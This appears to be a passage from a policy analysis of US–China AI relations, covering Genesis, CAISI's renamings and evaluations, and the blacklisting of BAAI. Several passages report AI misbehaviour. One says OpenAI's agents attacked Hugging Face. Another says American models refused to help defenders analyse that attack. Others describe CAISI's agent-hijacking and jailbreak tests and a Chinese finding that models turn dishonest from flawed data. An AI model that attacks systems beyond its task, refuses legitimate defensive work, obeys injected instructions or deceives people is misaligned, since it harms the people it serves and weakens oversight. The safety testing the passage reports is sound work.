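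Other Chinese researchers have studied Genesis for ideas. In February 2026 the US Energy Department published 26 problems for the mission to solve. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' library, analysed each problem in *对美国创世纪计划26个挑战的关键问题及AI解决方案的分析* (roughly "An analysis of the key problems and AI solutions in the 26 Genesis challenges"). They recorded the practical need behind it, the scientific difficulty and the proposed use of AI, then drew lessons for China's own strategy. This is the clearest known case of Genesis prompting work in China, and it was a literature review of a published American document.

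### A new name and a new Force

On 19 September 2026 Trump wrote on social media that he would create an "AI Force". Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported this in Chinese without comment but translated "Force" as *budui*, the usual word for a military unit. The military channel of the web portal China.com also treated the force as military in its headline, *特朗普称将组建AI部队 加速美军智能化转型* (2026), which announces AI troops and a faster shift to AI in the American armed forces.

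On 4 October, Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a committee led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with officials from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office. It has 120 days to assess the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend a role for the federal government, so its report is due at about the beginning of February 2027. According to VOA, the US government's overseas broadcaster, it has no regulatory authority of its own. Xinhua's English-language *Trump announces new federal task force to coordinate AI efforts* (2026) described it accurately, but someone who read only Chinese headlines in September could reasonably have thought it was a military force.

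The name came from a separate decision, Executive Order 14434, "Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence", which Trump signed on 29 September. The order requires federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in most official documents, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). Officials must also propose a definition, and until they do, the new term covers everything the old one did. The U.S. Department of Energy now presents Genesis as a way to harness "Super Intelligence" for energy, science and national security, although the programme has not changed.

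The renaming makes an American safety lab harder for foreign analysts to interpret. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system far beyond human ability, and the word in a project's name would once have been a strong warning that the government was trying to build one. Now a tool for sorting government forms could carry the same label, so a rival can learn almost nothing from it.

The Force comes closer than Genesis to having a safety purpose. Its reported charter covers biological dangers and threats to energy, transport and water systems, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The Force would also examine whether AI companies should have to report security breaches and attempts to get around their models' safeguards to the government. But the charter also covers the consequences of excessive regulation, and Trump announced the Force as a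 way to keep America ahead. Reuters reported that Clayton told the Wall Street Journal "the risk of not being first is high". Chinese readers therefore had both a safety task and a competitive one to consider.

In an essay of 15 October in the *Greater Bay Area Review*, a Chinese policy journal, Mei Yang reads the new name and the Force together as a sign that the United States is turning AI from a field of industrial innovation into a national strategic competition project. Mei argues that the grander name matters because it changes how Americans talk about AI, shifting attention to what the country stands to gain. If the public associates AI mainly with lost jobs, higher electricity bills and loss of control, politicians will restrict it, and the United States may lose its lead.

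Mei does not dismiss the safety side, and reads the administration as putting development and risk on separate tracks so that worries about future systems do not slow today's companies. "Artificial intelligence" would refer to the industry that America must expand, and "super intelligence" to dangerous systems that might come later. This reading is ingenious but fits the order badly, and Mei may have seen careful design in what was largely the president's taste in names. Trump told agencies to apply the new term to the systems they already use, and according to Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move*, the order's rationale is that current frontier systems have outgrown the old one.

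Mei's account of the Force has a similar weakness. Mei notes that the members come from intelligence, trade regulation, defence research and government administration, and compares the Force to China's leading groups, in which senior officials set a national task and then assign resources from several departments. But the Force can only make recommendations, whereas a leading group can direct ministries. Mei has probably made the American government look more like the Chinese one than it is, which is the kind of error Jervis would expect.

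The essay also describes American technology companies as partners in the project. Nvidia's chief executive now calls data centres "Super Intelligence Factories". Mei attributes this mostly to self-interest, since companies that adopt the state's language can expect lighter regulation and more official support. Mei concludes that companies and the state increasingly depend on each other.

Other scholars had reached similar conclusions before the renaming. *从技术到权力* ("From technology to power"; Cai and Wang, 2026) describes a change in the logic of American AI strategy during Trump's second term, and cites an earlier study which found that the strategy had become more confrontational and less concerned with governance. When Trump told the armed forces and intelligence agencies in June 2026 to adopt AI faster, Fudan's AI governance centre titled its commentary *From Industry Deregulation to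 Security Integration* (CGAIG, 2026). By October, Chinese analysts already had a theory about American AI policy, and Mei could fit the Force into it fairly easily.

### What the Chinese government said

Beijing's public statements were much milder than these commentaries, and the government seems to have said little or nothing officially about Genesis. After a summit in Washington in late September, journalists asked the Foreign Ministry about Trump's new name for AI. According to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026), a spokesperson answered that China respected the American choice, and that both technology and terms could be discussed further as AI developed. The Chinese army's news site carried the answer without comment.

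Trump had claimed that President Xi Jinping seemed to like the name. The Straits Times' *China says it ‘respects’ Trump’s ‘super intelligence’ switch from AI* notes that Beijing neither confirmed nor denied this. The ministry had good reason to be polite, since the two presidents had just met. It was also answering a question about vocabulary, three days before Trump signed the order and eight days before he announced the Force, so its answer cannot be evidence that Beijing was relaxed about either.

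China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs sometimes criticises American AI policy sharply. In March 2026, when a journalist asked about reports that the Pentagon wanted AI tools to search Chinese power grids and other sensitive networks for weaknesses, the ministry called the United States the leading source of instability in cyberspace (*Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks*, 2026). In January 2025 it said it "firmly opposes" American limits on exporting AI chips and model weights, according to Xinhua's *China says to take actions to safeguard interests against US AI restrictions* (2025). When American officials threatened sanctions on Chinese companies for allegedly copying American models, China's Ministry of Commerce accused Washington of politicising technology.

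All three protests concerned measures that would directly harm Chinese companies or networks. A research programme would directly harm neither, at least at first. If this pattern holds, Beijing might say nothing when an American safety lab opens, and protest only when an intelligence agency uses one of the lab's models against Chinese computers. The lab's founders could easily mistake the early silence for acceptance.

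At the September summit, the Chinese and American governments agreed to hold a regular AI dialogue, with the next round in November, and to open a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to NDTV Profit's *China-US AI Talks*. American officials have suggested that each side alert the other to cyberattacks or unexpected behaviour by autonomous systems. By October neither government had announced a detailed agreement, and VOA reports that each worries about exposing its technical weaknesses or intelligence capabilities.

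In November Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA reports that the agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks. Rong and Hu had wanted much the same thing in 2025, so it may have real support in the Chinese military. But it is a weak signal, because neither government has said which decisions it covers, nobody outside can check a commander's use of software, and a state with hostile aims could promise the same. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, welcomed the understanding but wanted concrete cases in which an AI error could start or escalate a war.

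The two governments held talks despite analysts' suspicion. Mei expects the two countries to keep competing and cooperating, with each trying to hold back the other's development while both try to prevent accidents.

### Whether China sped up

If Genesis had alarmed Beijing, one might expect a new Chinese programme, new funding, or an official citing the American programme to justify either. Three Chinese steps came soon enough after an American announcement to be possible responses.

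| Chinese step | Timing | What already existed |
|---|---|---|
| An AI agent for research on the national supercomputing network | 23 December 2025, a month after Genesis | The network, launched in 2023 |
| A computing cluster for AI in science at Zhengzhou, doubled in two months | April 2026, five months after Genesis | A national programme on AI in science, from March 2023 |
| Party and government guidelines with 19 measures | October 2026, days after the Force | The "AI+" plan to spread AI through the economy, from August 2025 |

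The agent looks most like an answer to Genesis. It takes a request in ordinary language, breaks the research into tasks, runs the simulations and writes a report. The Star's *China launches super-powered AI science system* (2026), republished from Hong Kong's South China Morning Post, presents it as China's way to "take on" Genesis. But the sponsors quoted in the article talk about better tools for scientists and a new way to organise research, and none of them mentions the American programme. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' *China Launches Scientific-Computing Agent for Supercomputing Network* (2025) also emphasises what the agent can do. The agent already handled nearly 100 kinds of scientific task, and a month would have been very little time to build it in response to Genesis.

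The same newspaper article calls Genesis "Washington's answer" to China's AI+ plan of August 2025. Each country's programme therefore appears as a reply to the other's, and a reader could infer a spiral of escalation without evidence that either government acted because of the other. Policy analysts can make the same mistake if they assume that one announcement caused the next because it came first.

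China's work on AI for science began well before Genesis. *Inside China's "AI for Science" Strategy* (Goodrich, 2026) traces the term "AI for Science" to the mathematician E Weinan in 2018 and the first dedicated institute to Beijing in 2021. China's science ministry and national science foundation launched their joint programme in March 2023. Goodrich thinks American officials only recently began to discuss the subject in similar terms. Washington, if anyone, was probably catching up in 2025, which is also how Li explained Genesis.

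The Zhengzhou cluster is better evidence of acceleration, because it doubled in size in two months. It now has 60,000 specialised processors, according to China Daily. But The Star's *China doubles ‘AI for science’ computing scale in two months* (2026) stresses that none of the chips is American. China has had to rely more on its own chips because Washington restricts sales of the best American ones. Sugon, which built the cluster, sells computers and so has a commercial reason to show that its domestic hardware works. Export controls and Sugon's commercial interests explain the pace at least as well as Genesis does.

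The October guidelines are very unlikely to have been a response to the Force, since officials would have needed more than a few days to negotiate 19 measures across the Party and the government. They also do not resemble a crash programme. They call for technological self-reliance, wider use of AI in industry, and systems to monitor risks and handle emergencies. They discourage speculative or duplicated investment, which a government in a panic would probably tolerate.

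Commercial rivalry accounts for much of the remaining pressure to build stronger models. The founder of DeepSeek has said his company's goal is AGI, and the head of Zhipu, another Chinese developer, says it was founded to explore what AGI is. In January 2026 Lin Junyang, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, said American labs had ten to a hundred times as much computing power as Chinese ones. Even without the Genesis Mission, a company in that position would want more chips and would be competing with OpenAI, Google and its Chinese rivals.

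None of these public steps can therefore be traced to Genesis or the Force, but that does not show that Beijing did nothing. The Soviet government approved its 1985 missile-defence programmes in secret, and China's military research is at least as hard to observe. The Soviet decision also came almost 28 months after Reagan's speech. If Beijing took as long to respond to Genesis, it would decide in March 2028.

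## How a government AI safety institute looks to the country whose models it tests

The Genesis Mission was never presented as a safety programme. But the United States has one government body that began with "safety" in its name, a small testing centre inside NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. It trains no frontier models, so it is not the kind of lab Hammond proposed, but it has published several evaluations of Chinese models. Its name, tasks and chain of command have all changed within three years.

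### Three names

The Biden administration announced the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at an international summit in Britain. *Gina Raimondo Unveils New US AI Safety Institute Leaders* (Cooper, 2024) reports that in April 2024 Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo put Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher, in charge of evaluating models for national-security concerns. Raimondo also promised to work "in lockstep with our allies", which a Chinese reader would have understood to exclude China.

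In June 2025 her successor, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described its main role as more or less unchanged. It would still test models, write voluntary guidance and deal with developers on the government's behalf.

The centre's new duties probably mattered more abroad than the removal of "safety" from its name. Lutnick told it to compare American AI with that of adversaries and to look for hidden weaknesses in foreign systems. It was also to resist "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology and "ensure US dominance of international AI standards", according to the announcement quoted in Oduro (2025), *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable*. According to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*,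 the centre's partners would include the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the export controls on chips.

Some officials wanted the centre to do less testing. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, complained in July 2025 that Biden had "hijacked" NIST to evaluate threats to humanity's survival, and wanted it to return to measurement and standards, according to FedScoop's *Kratsios*. But the centre kept testing, and in May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let it examine their models before release. It had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to match Trump's plans (Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*).

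Meanwhile the White House was taking closer control of the centre. In April it forced out the new director, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. In June officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told the centre to stop publishing its assessments while agencies carried out a new executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Trump's "Super Intelligence" order then gave the centre its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

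In October the Singapore broadcaster CNA, in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, relayed a report that three of the testing agency's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. The Associated Press followed in November with an article that Broadband Breakfast carried as *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Two former officials told the AP that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing research.

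The centre's budget for fiscal 2026 is $10 million, unchanged from the previous two years (FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*). A bill in the House of Representatives would double it, and the bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will eventually need about $100 million. The current annual budget would cover about a twentieth of GPT-4's training run, on Hammond's highest figure, so nobody abroad has reason to suspect the centre of secretly training a frontier model.

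### Testing DeepSeek and its successors

On 30 September 2025 the centre published its first evaluation of a Chinese developer, described in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. In a letter published by the U.S. Senate (2025) that August, lawmakers had asked Lutnick how he would use the centre to investigate the harm that Chinese AI applications might do to Americans.

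The testers ran three DeepSeek models and four American ones, from OpenAI and Anthropic, on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20 per cent more of the software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. One American model cost 35 per cent less on average for similar performance.

Two of the security tests are ordinary work for a safety institute. In the first, testers tried to hijack AI agents by feeding them malicious instructions during a user's task. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to obey as those built on the American frontier models. In the second, testers used a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards, and the same DeepSeek model answered 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, against 8 per cent for the American models. Another test was political. DeepSeek's models repeated four times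 as many "inaccurate and misleading" Communist Party narratives as the American ones.

Lutnick, the minister responsible for the testers, introduced the results as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI". He said that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". A Chinese engineer could have used the hijacking figures as a list of faults to repair, but Lutnick had announced them as a victory.

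The centre's later reports are drier. They cover four more models from three Chinese companies.

| Model and date of report | Capability | Safeguards and politics |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot AI), December 2025 | The most capable Chinese model at its release, but behind leading American ones | Agreed with about 26% of Party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | About eight months behind the American frontier; cheaper than a comparable American model on 5 of 7 benchmarks | Not covered |
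| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai), July 2026 | Similar to GPT-5.2, released in December 2025 | No publicly known attack hijacked it, but it refused none of the tasks that involved building software exploits |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI), July 2026 | Reached step 17 of a 32-step simulated network attack on average; the best American models reached 28.5 | Did not stop itself attempting offensive cyber operations |

Several of these findings favour the Chinese companies. In its report on V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek had the better price, reversing the 2025 result. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model was probably harder to hijack than other open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download). Testers who only wanted to discredit Chinese AI would have had little reason to publish either finding, so a fair-minded analyst in Beijing should count both as modest evidence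 of honest measurement.

The analyst could also doubt the results. Some of the benchmarks are private, so outsiders cannot repeat the tests. The Decoder, a Western news site, wrote in *China is falling behind in the AI race* that CAISI "likely has its own political agenda". It noted that CAISI shows a widening gap between American and Chinese models, while an independent index shows the gap staying about the same. In its report, CAISI responds to the suspicion of cherry-picking by saying that it committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results.

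The cyber scores would also interest a Chinese military reader. In a joint test with Britain's institute, CAISI (2026) found that the most capable models turned an average of 20 out of 41 real software flaws into attacks that gave full control of the target, while Kimi K3 managed none. Testers worried about Chinese safeguards had therefore also documented that American models were much better at breaking into computers. The centre's concern is technically sound, since anyone who downloads an open-weight model can strip out its safeguards, while American companies keep their strongest models on their own servers. But the centre is assuming that the dangerous user is a criminal or a foreign state. A Chinese officer who had read that the National Security Agency was using Mythos would worry about the agency instead.

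Both July reports came out after the White House had told the centre to stop publishing. Officials may have allowed exceptions, perhaps because the Chinese models were already public and there were no company secrets to protect. From Beijing's perspective, however, American security officials had halted the centre's public work in June, and the next two models it reported on were Chinese.

### What Beijing answered

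Neither the Chinese government nor DeepSeek is known to have replied publicly to the 2025 evaluation, but Beijing responded within a day to two American actions in the autumn of 2026.

On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cyber-defence agency accused Chinese developers of distilling American models (training their own models on the outputs) on an industrial scale. China's Commerce Ministry called the claims groundless and promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used them to suppress Chinese companies (Associated Press, in Broadband Breakfast, *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation*, 2026). The ministry also accused the United States of using its security agencies to serve private commercial interests (National Law Review, *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation*, 2026).

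On 19 October the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems. China objected the next day, according to SecurityWeek's *China Defends DeepSeek After US Ban of Its AI From Government Systems* (2026). The department acted because data might reach China and the models might contain malware or other vulnerabilities, according to Business Standard's *US bans Chinese AI DeepSeek from civilian government agency IT systems* (2026). The reported reasons did not include CAISI's tests, and the Commerce Department had already banned DeepSeek from its own devices.

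This fits the earlier pattern, in which Beijing protested measures that directly harmed Chinese companies or networks. A bad test score harms a company only if customers or officials act on it.

Chinese commentators have noticed that risk reports might put customers off Chinese models. In September 2026 Wang Shouyang of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and his team told the state newspaper Global Times that publishing such reports was a "typical tactic for manufacturing a chilling effect" (*GT investigates* (2026)). They meant reports by think tanks, universities and security firms, not the government's centre. But the newspaper could support the charge with American sources. Axios had quoted someone familiar with government discussions who described a push to publicise possible backdoors in Chinese models and expected a chilling effect. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, had recommended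 creating "large amounts of regulatory risk" around Chinese models.

The Chinese journal *Wenhua Zongheng* (2026) came closer to the centre's own work when it translated a paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. The paper proposes that the Commerce Department publish a national-security assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese model release. The editors wrote in their introduction that these "security threats" ultimately serve to lobby the American state into suppressing China.

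Other Chinese experts dispute what counts as a security fault. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, Hugging Face asked leading American models to help analyse the attack. The models refused because they could not tell a defender from an attacker, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2. In Global Times' *Chinese open-source model helps US system rein in rogue agent*, Chen Jing, of a Chinese technology think tank, pointed to the irony of American "national security guardrails". CAISI had listed GLM-5.2's compliance with requests to help build exploits as a gap in the model's safeguards, but Chen considered the same sort of permissiveness useful to defenders. Engineers could sincerely hold either view for reasons unrelated to China.

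In the Global Times article *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, Liu Wei, a researcher at a Beijing university, made the most general version of the complaint, that Washington habitually confuses commercial and technological competition with national security. Global Times belongs to the Communist Party's main newspaper group and chooses experts who support its line, so these remarks show what Chinese readers are told more reliably than what officials believe.

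### What a reader in Beijing could infer about "safety"

American testing of Chinese models is weak evidence of a competitive purpose, with a likelihood ratio close to 1. An honest safety institute would test them too, because they are widely used, anyone can download them, and dangerous biological advice is dangerous whichever country's model gives it.

Political talk about winning is weak evidence, and the centre's written mandate is stronger. One of its tasks, on Lutnick's instruction, is to secure American dominance of standards, and its parent department exists partly to promote American business. A reader in Beijing could reasonably conclude that the testers measure honestly and that their superiors choose what to measure and how to announce it.

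American and Chinese developers also deal with the centre on different terms. None of the agreements announced in May was with a Chinese company. American developers can discuss a fault with the testers before a model goes on sale, whereas the centre downloaded the Chinese model GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers. The lack of agreements with Chinese companies has ordinary explanations, including mutual distrust, but it means the centre can help American developers privately while it reports on Chinese developers in public.

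The word "safety" in the institute's name turned out to matter little. The centre went on testing after the 2025 renaming, although observers had expected it to turn from safety towards acceleration, according to Axios. Anyone who relied on "safety" in the old name would also have misjudged how much security work the institute was doing. A Chinese reader might have seen little contrast between safety and security anyway, because Chinese normally uses one word, *anquan*, for both.

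The changes since June 2026 are more troubling for a future safety lab. In the worked example, a civilian ministry and regular publications reassured the imaginary analyst most, lowering the probability of a disguise from 0.30 to 0.16. CAISI had both. Officials then ordered it to stop publishing and changed its reporting line, though it stayed in the Commerce Department. The public knows about the new reporting line through unnamed officials, and an analyst who looked only at the organisation chart would have missed it. If the analyst decided that a civilian ministry and regular publications were worthless as evidence, the probability would return to 0.30, and the state with the lower threshold of 0.25 would accelerate.

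The centre's move to the White House may have innocent causes, though the case can be read more pessimistically. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department, and some people told the Associated Press that the move could bring the centre more prominence and money. Kratsios, who in 2025 had wanted less safety evaluation, told Congress in July 2026 that the centre could use more resources.

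Distrust of the label is also weak evidence of how Beijing would respond to a training run. China could ignore CAISI's reports with little risk, because a test does not make any American model stronger. But a state lab that trained a frontier model would add to US capabilities, whatever Chinese officials thought of its name.

### Britain's institute and the international network

Britain made a partly comparable change in February 2025, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI), a few months before Lutnick renamed the American institute. Ministers said the British institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, and not on bias or freedom of speech.

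AISI is much larger than the American centre. It has a budget of about £66 million a year, received £240 million from the government in 2025, and employs more than 100 technical staff, according to a Bloomberg column carried by Mint. It cannot compel companies to cooperate, but they do, and Anthropic gave it early access to Mythos. In late 2024, under their original names, the British and American institutes published joint tests of models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

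A Chinese analyst might trust the British testers more than the American ones, since Britain has no company of its own on the level of OpenAI or DeepSeek to protect. Google DeepMind is based in London but belongs to an American company. AISI's record of testing American models also helps. The joint report on Kimi K3 in July 2026 probably weakened that advantage, because in it AISI assessed a Chinese product together with an American institute whose mandate includes American dominance.

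The two institutes also belong to a network that governments launched in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. China was not among them, although a year earlier it had signed the British summit's declaration, in which governments agreed to cooperate on AI risks. The network has since dropped "safety" from its name as well, and NIST now calls it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science.

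China has sponsored an organisation of its own. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries from Asia, Africa, Latin America and Europe signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization, according to Huanqiu, Global Times' Chinese-language site. Moonshot released Kimi K3 the same day, and the British and American testers published their joint report on it a week later.

If Chinese institutes remain outside the older network, a Western safety lab could not rely on that network to reassure Beijing. Members could repeat the lab's experiments and vouch for the results, but China would have to take the word of the United States and its partners. The lab would need a separate arrangement with Chinese testers, and its government would have to decide how much of a dangerous model to show them.

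## How Washington reads China's state-backed AI laboratories

China already has something closer to Hammond's lab than anything in the United States. At least two of its state-backed laboratories train their own large models and publish AI safety research, though neither exists only for safety or clearly works at the frontier. The US government judged one of them in a published decision, which offers some idea of how much weight a suspicious rival gives a laboratory's safety work.

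### Two laboratories

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) opened in 2018 with backing from China's science ministry and the Beijing city government. It describes itself as a "non-governmental, non-profit research institution", according to the South China Morning Post. Its researchers build models and give them away. Cheng (2025), in *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List*, reports that by March 2025 the academy had released about 200 models and nearly 100 datasets, and that it claimed more than 600 million downloads. *Emu3.5* (2025) presents a later model that generates images containing dense English or Chinese text and mathematical formulas.

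The academy says it has actively participated in international dialogues on AI safety. At its annual conference in June 2024, the heads of four Chinese AI companies, including Zhipu and Moonshot, joined the academy's Wang Zhongyuan to discuss the road to AGI, according to a photo caption in The Wire China (2025). An American analyst could cite either the safety dialogues or the AGI discussion in an assessment of the academy.

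The Shanghai AI Laboratory, which the Shanghai government backs, specialises in models for science. In March 2026 it presented *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026), a model with a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), four times as many as its August 2025 predecessor. The team says the model has mastered over 100 specialised tasks in chemistry, materials, life sciences and earth sciences, and can plan and carry out scientific work by itself. They place its general ability in the top tier of open-source models, which is at most a claim to be near the frontier, and say it beats proprietary models on some scientific tasks.

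The same laboratory tests other developers' models for danger, using a framework it wrote with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. Its first test report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), covers 18 Chinese, American and French models and seven kinds of risk, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and deception. The researchers define yellow lines, which are early warnings, and red lines, which mark intolerable outcomes. A model that crosses a yellow line needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If it crosses a red line, its developer should suspend development or deployment until the risk is under control.

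No model crossed a red line, but most crossed the yellow line for persuasion, and the researchers could not rule out that most had also crossed it for biology and chemistry. They ran some of the tests on Inspect, free software from Britain's AI Security Institute, so a Chinese state-backed laboratory and a Western safety institute already use some of the same tools.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) updated the report that February with eight Chinese models and five from American companies. They found that a model could become dishonest across unrelated subjects if as little as 1 to 5 per cent of its training data was flawed. One of the remedies they tested cut models' shifts in opinion under persuasion by up to 62 per cent. Both reports call AI safety a "global public good", and the researchers graded American and Chinese models on the same risks, without Lutnick's talk of adversaries.

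A suspicious American reader would notice that neither report covers any of the laboratory's own models, although the predecessor of Intern-S1-Pro had been out for about five months when the second round of testing closed. The second report also did not repeat the biological and chemical tests, the area where the first report's conclusion that models were safe was least certain. A month later the laboratory presented a much larger model with broad skills in chemistry and the life sciences. The omissions may be innocent, since researchers often prefer not to grade their own employer's product and may have wanted to test the models most people use. But an American official could not learn from these reports how dangerous the laboratory's own models are.

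### The Entity List

On 25 March 2025 the US Commerce Department added BAAI to its Entity List, which names organisations that American companies may not supply without a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security's notice, *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), appeared in the Federal Register three days later. A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments made the decision. It found that BAAI and a company called Beijing Innovation Wisdom Technology had acquired or tried to acquire American goods "in support of China's military modernization", and said the two had developed large AI models and advanced computing chips "for defense purposes".

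The law requires "specific and articulable facts" for a listing, but the committee did not publish any. It gave the same reason for both organisations, which have offices on the same floor of a Beijing building, so a reader can't tell which one is supposed to have made the models and which the chips. The government may have good intelligence behind the finding, but nobody outside it can check.

BAAI now needs a licence for anything American export rules cover, including some goods made abroad, and officials refuse one by default. Lutnick, who would rename the American safety institute that June, said the government would not let adversaries use American technology "to bolster their own militaries and threaten American lives", according to the Taipei Times (2025).

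The notice does not mention BAAI's safety work. The committee had no legal reason to weigh it, because the test is whether an organisation has taken part in activities contrary to American security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of doing so. A laboratory that publishes excellent safety research and also builds models for the army meets that test. Officials may have discussed the safety dialogues in private, but the rules gave them no way to count the dialogues in BAAI's favour. In the worked example, regular safety publications multiplied the analyst's odds of a disguise by 0.8, whereas the committee's procedure in effect leaves those odds unchanged.

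Listing a laboratory also takes much less effort from Washington than accelerating a national programme, so officials don't need to be very sure. Suppose one laboratory could do less harm than a whole hostile programme, so that *L* in the earlier formula is 4. If the burden of listing is 0.1 and the danger of provoking an honest rival is 0.3, the threshold is 0.4/4.3, or about 0.09. A state with these invented numbers would list a laboratory even if it put the chance of military work at only one in ten. The listing is therefore weaker evidence of what American officials believed about BAAI than it seems. It is also hard to undo, because the committee can add an organisation by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one.

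BAAI said within a day that it was "shocked" and that the decision was wrong and "without any factual basis", according to ABC News' *US adds Chinese tech firms to its export control list*. It asked Washington to withdraw the listing, and pointed out that its research was public and that it had taken part in safety dialogues abroad.

Open publication helps its case less than it might seem. American analysts can download BAAI's models and examine them, which they could not do with a secret military system. But the Chinese army can download them too, without a contract or even a telephone call. BAAI could sincerely deny working for the armed forces while the armed forces used its models. (The committee's charge goes further, since it says that BAAI itself developed models for defence.)

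The Shanghai AI Laboratory was not among the 12 organisations in the notice, and the committee does not explain omissions. Both laboratories could cite safety work, so that work alone cannot explain why Washington treated them differently. The committee might have had intelligence about military contracts, or might simply have noticed one laboratory first.

The Wire China expected the blacklisting of BAAI to make it harder for countries to cooperate on AI risks. Some cooperation continued. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai that summer, Chinese and foreign scientists signed a "Shanghai Consensus" calling for red lines, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. The Shanghai laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, and the Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio both appeared at a safety forum there in 2026. Washington had added Zhipu, now called Z.ai, to the Entity List in January 2025. In November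 2026 its staff and Concordia AI published a framework for managing the risks of models that anyone can download (Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*). Chinese developers evidently have reasons for safety work other than American approval, and they would be unwise to expect much of that approval.

### How the 2017 plan became a race

American suspicion of Chinese AI had been growing for years before the listing. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its New Generation AI Development Plan, which aimed to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, American technology and defence circles noticed at once. The consultancy Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS, in a sponsored magazine article, described a contest at least as consequential as the space race.

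Companies soon used the fear of China to argue against regulation and for more defence spending. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America described an open secret in the capital: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done." In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, questioned in the Senate after a privacy scandal, warned that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. Defence contractors including Palantir and Scale AI pressed for a bigger Pentagon AI budget, and both won large contracts in this period. The department's request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. In January 2025 Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, bought a full-page advertisement in the *Washington Post* telling the new president that "America Must Win the AI War".

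Officials used the argument too. Mark Esper, the defence secretary, cited China's ambitions in 2019 when he asked technology companies to work with the military. That October the Commerce Department put three Chinese AI companies, SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu, on the Entity List. Fortune (2019) reported the decision in the context of American anxiety about China's 2030 goal. Megvii protested that there were "no grounds" for the listing and that projects in Xinjiang brought in only about 1 per cent of its revenue.

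The 2017 plan was about leadership in AI generally. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, senior Biden administration officials came to believe that AGI might arrive soon and that whoever had it first would keep a lasting advantage. Washington already thought it was in a race, and they applied this belief to it. They raised *L* in the earlier formula, the loss from leaving a rival unanswered, without new evidence about what Beijing was trying to build.

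*Transformer* criticizes the race story in an article that draws on research its author co-wrote. It concedes that some advocates had legitimate concerns, and it discloses that its main funder supported several of the policy groups that shaped the Biden administration's thinking. A lobbyist's interest in a claim doesn't make it false, so whether Washington overestimated China depends on what China was doing.

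### What Beijing seems to be aiming at

Chan, who testified that Beijing's goal is general-purpose technology and not AGI, describes several Chinese races at once. Developers compete to make models cheaper to run, partly because they have fewer chips. They release models openly so that people around the world will adopt them. Policymakers want AI in factories, cars and robots, where China's manufacturing helps, and they want the country to make its own chips. He reads the 2017 plan as part of these efforts, because officials geared it towards putting AI into industries such as manufacturing and health care.

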